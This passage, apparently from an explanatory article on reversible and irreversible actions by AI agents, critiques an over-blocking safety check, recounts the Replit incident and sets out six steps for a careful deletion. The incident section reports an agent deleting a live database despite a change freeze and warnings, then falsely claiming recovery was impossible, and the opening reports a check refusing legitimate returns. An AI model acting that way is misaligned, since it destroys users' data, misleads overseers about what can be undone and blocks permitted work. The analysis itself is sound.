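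The shop results probably reflect legitimate requests that the program refused. With one model, the program blocked 150 returns and 103 exchanges because the rules treated them as effects on outsiders. Returning a parcel is hard to reverse, but it may be what the customer wants. The program blocks any action that scores below 0.80, however useful it would be.

The airline gains may not come from the search either. In one variation, Kang and colleagues allowed only exact inverses. The airline's tools had none, so the program refused nearly every change, yet reward rose by 0.087, against 0.080 for the full method in the same set of tests. A weak agent may make so many wrong changes that blocking almost every change helps. Nobody labelled the blocked actions as harmful or harmless, so the experiment doesn't measure how much damage the check prevented.

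### The Replit database deletion

In July 2025, an AI agent made by the software company Replit deleted a live database belonging to SaaStr, a community for people who run software businesses. SaaStr's founder, Jason Lemkin, was using the agent to build an app and had ordered a freeze on all changes. SaaStr says the agent deleted 1,206 executive records and more than 1,196 company profiles, and that it had not followed eleven warnings written in capital letters.

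The agent then told Lemkin that recovery was impossible because it had destroyed every version of the database. The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database* (2025) quotes his 19 July post saying that the rollback had worked after all. Fortune (2025) also reports that he recovered the data, but describes the recovery as manual.

Replit's own documentation contradicted the agent. According to a quick-start guide quoted by The Stack, a rollback reverses both code and database changes and discards everything done since the checkpoint. Neon, which supplies the underlying database technology, also describes checkpoints that save both the code and the database. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, explained that the agent lacked access to the right internal documents, according to TechTarget's *Replit AI agent snafu 'shot across the bow' for vibe coding*.

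The deletion belonged in R4 by the agent's account, but a record of the earlier state existed, and Lemkin could restore it. If no outsider had acted on the missing data, the deletion was in R1 for him, and in R3 for an agent that needed his help to start the rollback. Wrongly reporting that an action can't be undone can make a loss permanent. A user who believes the data is gone may start to rebuild it by hand, and a later rollback would erase the new work. Lemkin told Fortune that he would now challenge such a claim from the agent.

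The case also shows the difference between telling an agent not to do something and making it unable to. The agent had write access to the live database throughout the freeze. Masad promised to give every app separate databases for development and live use, which removes that access by default. He also announced a mode in which the agent can only discuss plans, though SaaStr doubts that this will enforce a freeze.

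### Six steps for one deletion

For example, an agent might have to remove 300 inactive customers from a company's database, using a tool that also emails each one a farewell. It can handle the task in the following order.

1. Classify the action. The emails reach outsiders, so the action is in R4 even if the company has a backup. Looking up the class takes almost no time, but someone has to write the entry and keep it up to date.
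2. Save the earlier state. The agent copies the 300 accounts and restores one of them in a test database to make sure the copy works. This takes some storage and a few minutes, and the company now has a second set of personal data to protect.
3. Prefer a reversible route. The agent turns off the emails and marks the accounts as inactive instead of deleting them. Anyone with access can reverse this. The cost is a more cluttered database, and every other program that uses it has to skip the marked accounts.
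4. Postpone the irreversible step. The agent schedules the deletion of the accounts and the copy for 30 days later. Suppose six of the customers are still active, deleting one of them by mistake costs the company $50, and four of the six try to log in during the month. Waiting then saves $200. If it costs $30 to keep the accounts for another month, the delay is worth $170. A legal duty to delete the data at once could make waiting far too expensive.
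5. Ask. Before the final deletion, the agent asks one person to approve the whole list. Two mistakes remain, which would cost $100. If the person has a one-in-five chance of spotting each of them, the request is worth $20, minus the person's time. Asking earlier, before marking the accounts, would have gained very little because that step was easy to reverse. Frequent requests also encourage people to approve without looking closely.
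6. Record. From the start, the agent logs each change, its class, the location of the copy and the name of whoever approved the deletion. This takes little storage, but the log shouldn't contain the customers' data, or it will outlast the deletion. If someone reverses the change during the 30 days, the log helps them find accounts that a colleague has edited since, and leave those edits alone.

Few actions need all six steps. An agent that renames a private draft can classify the action, record the old name and carry on.
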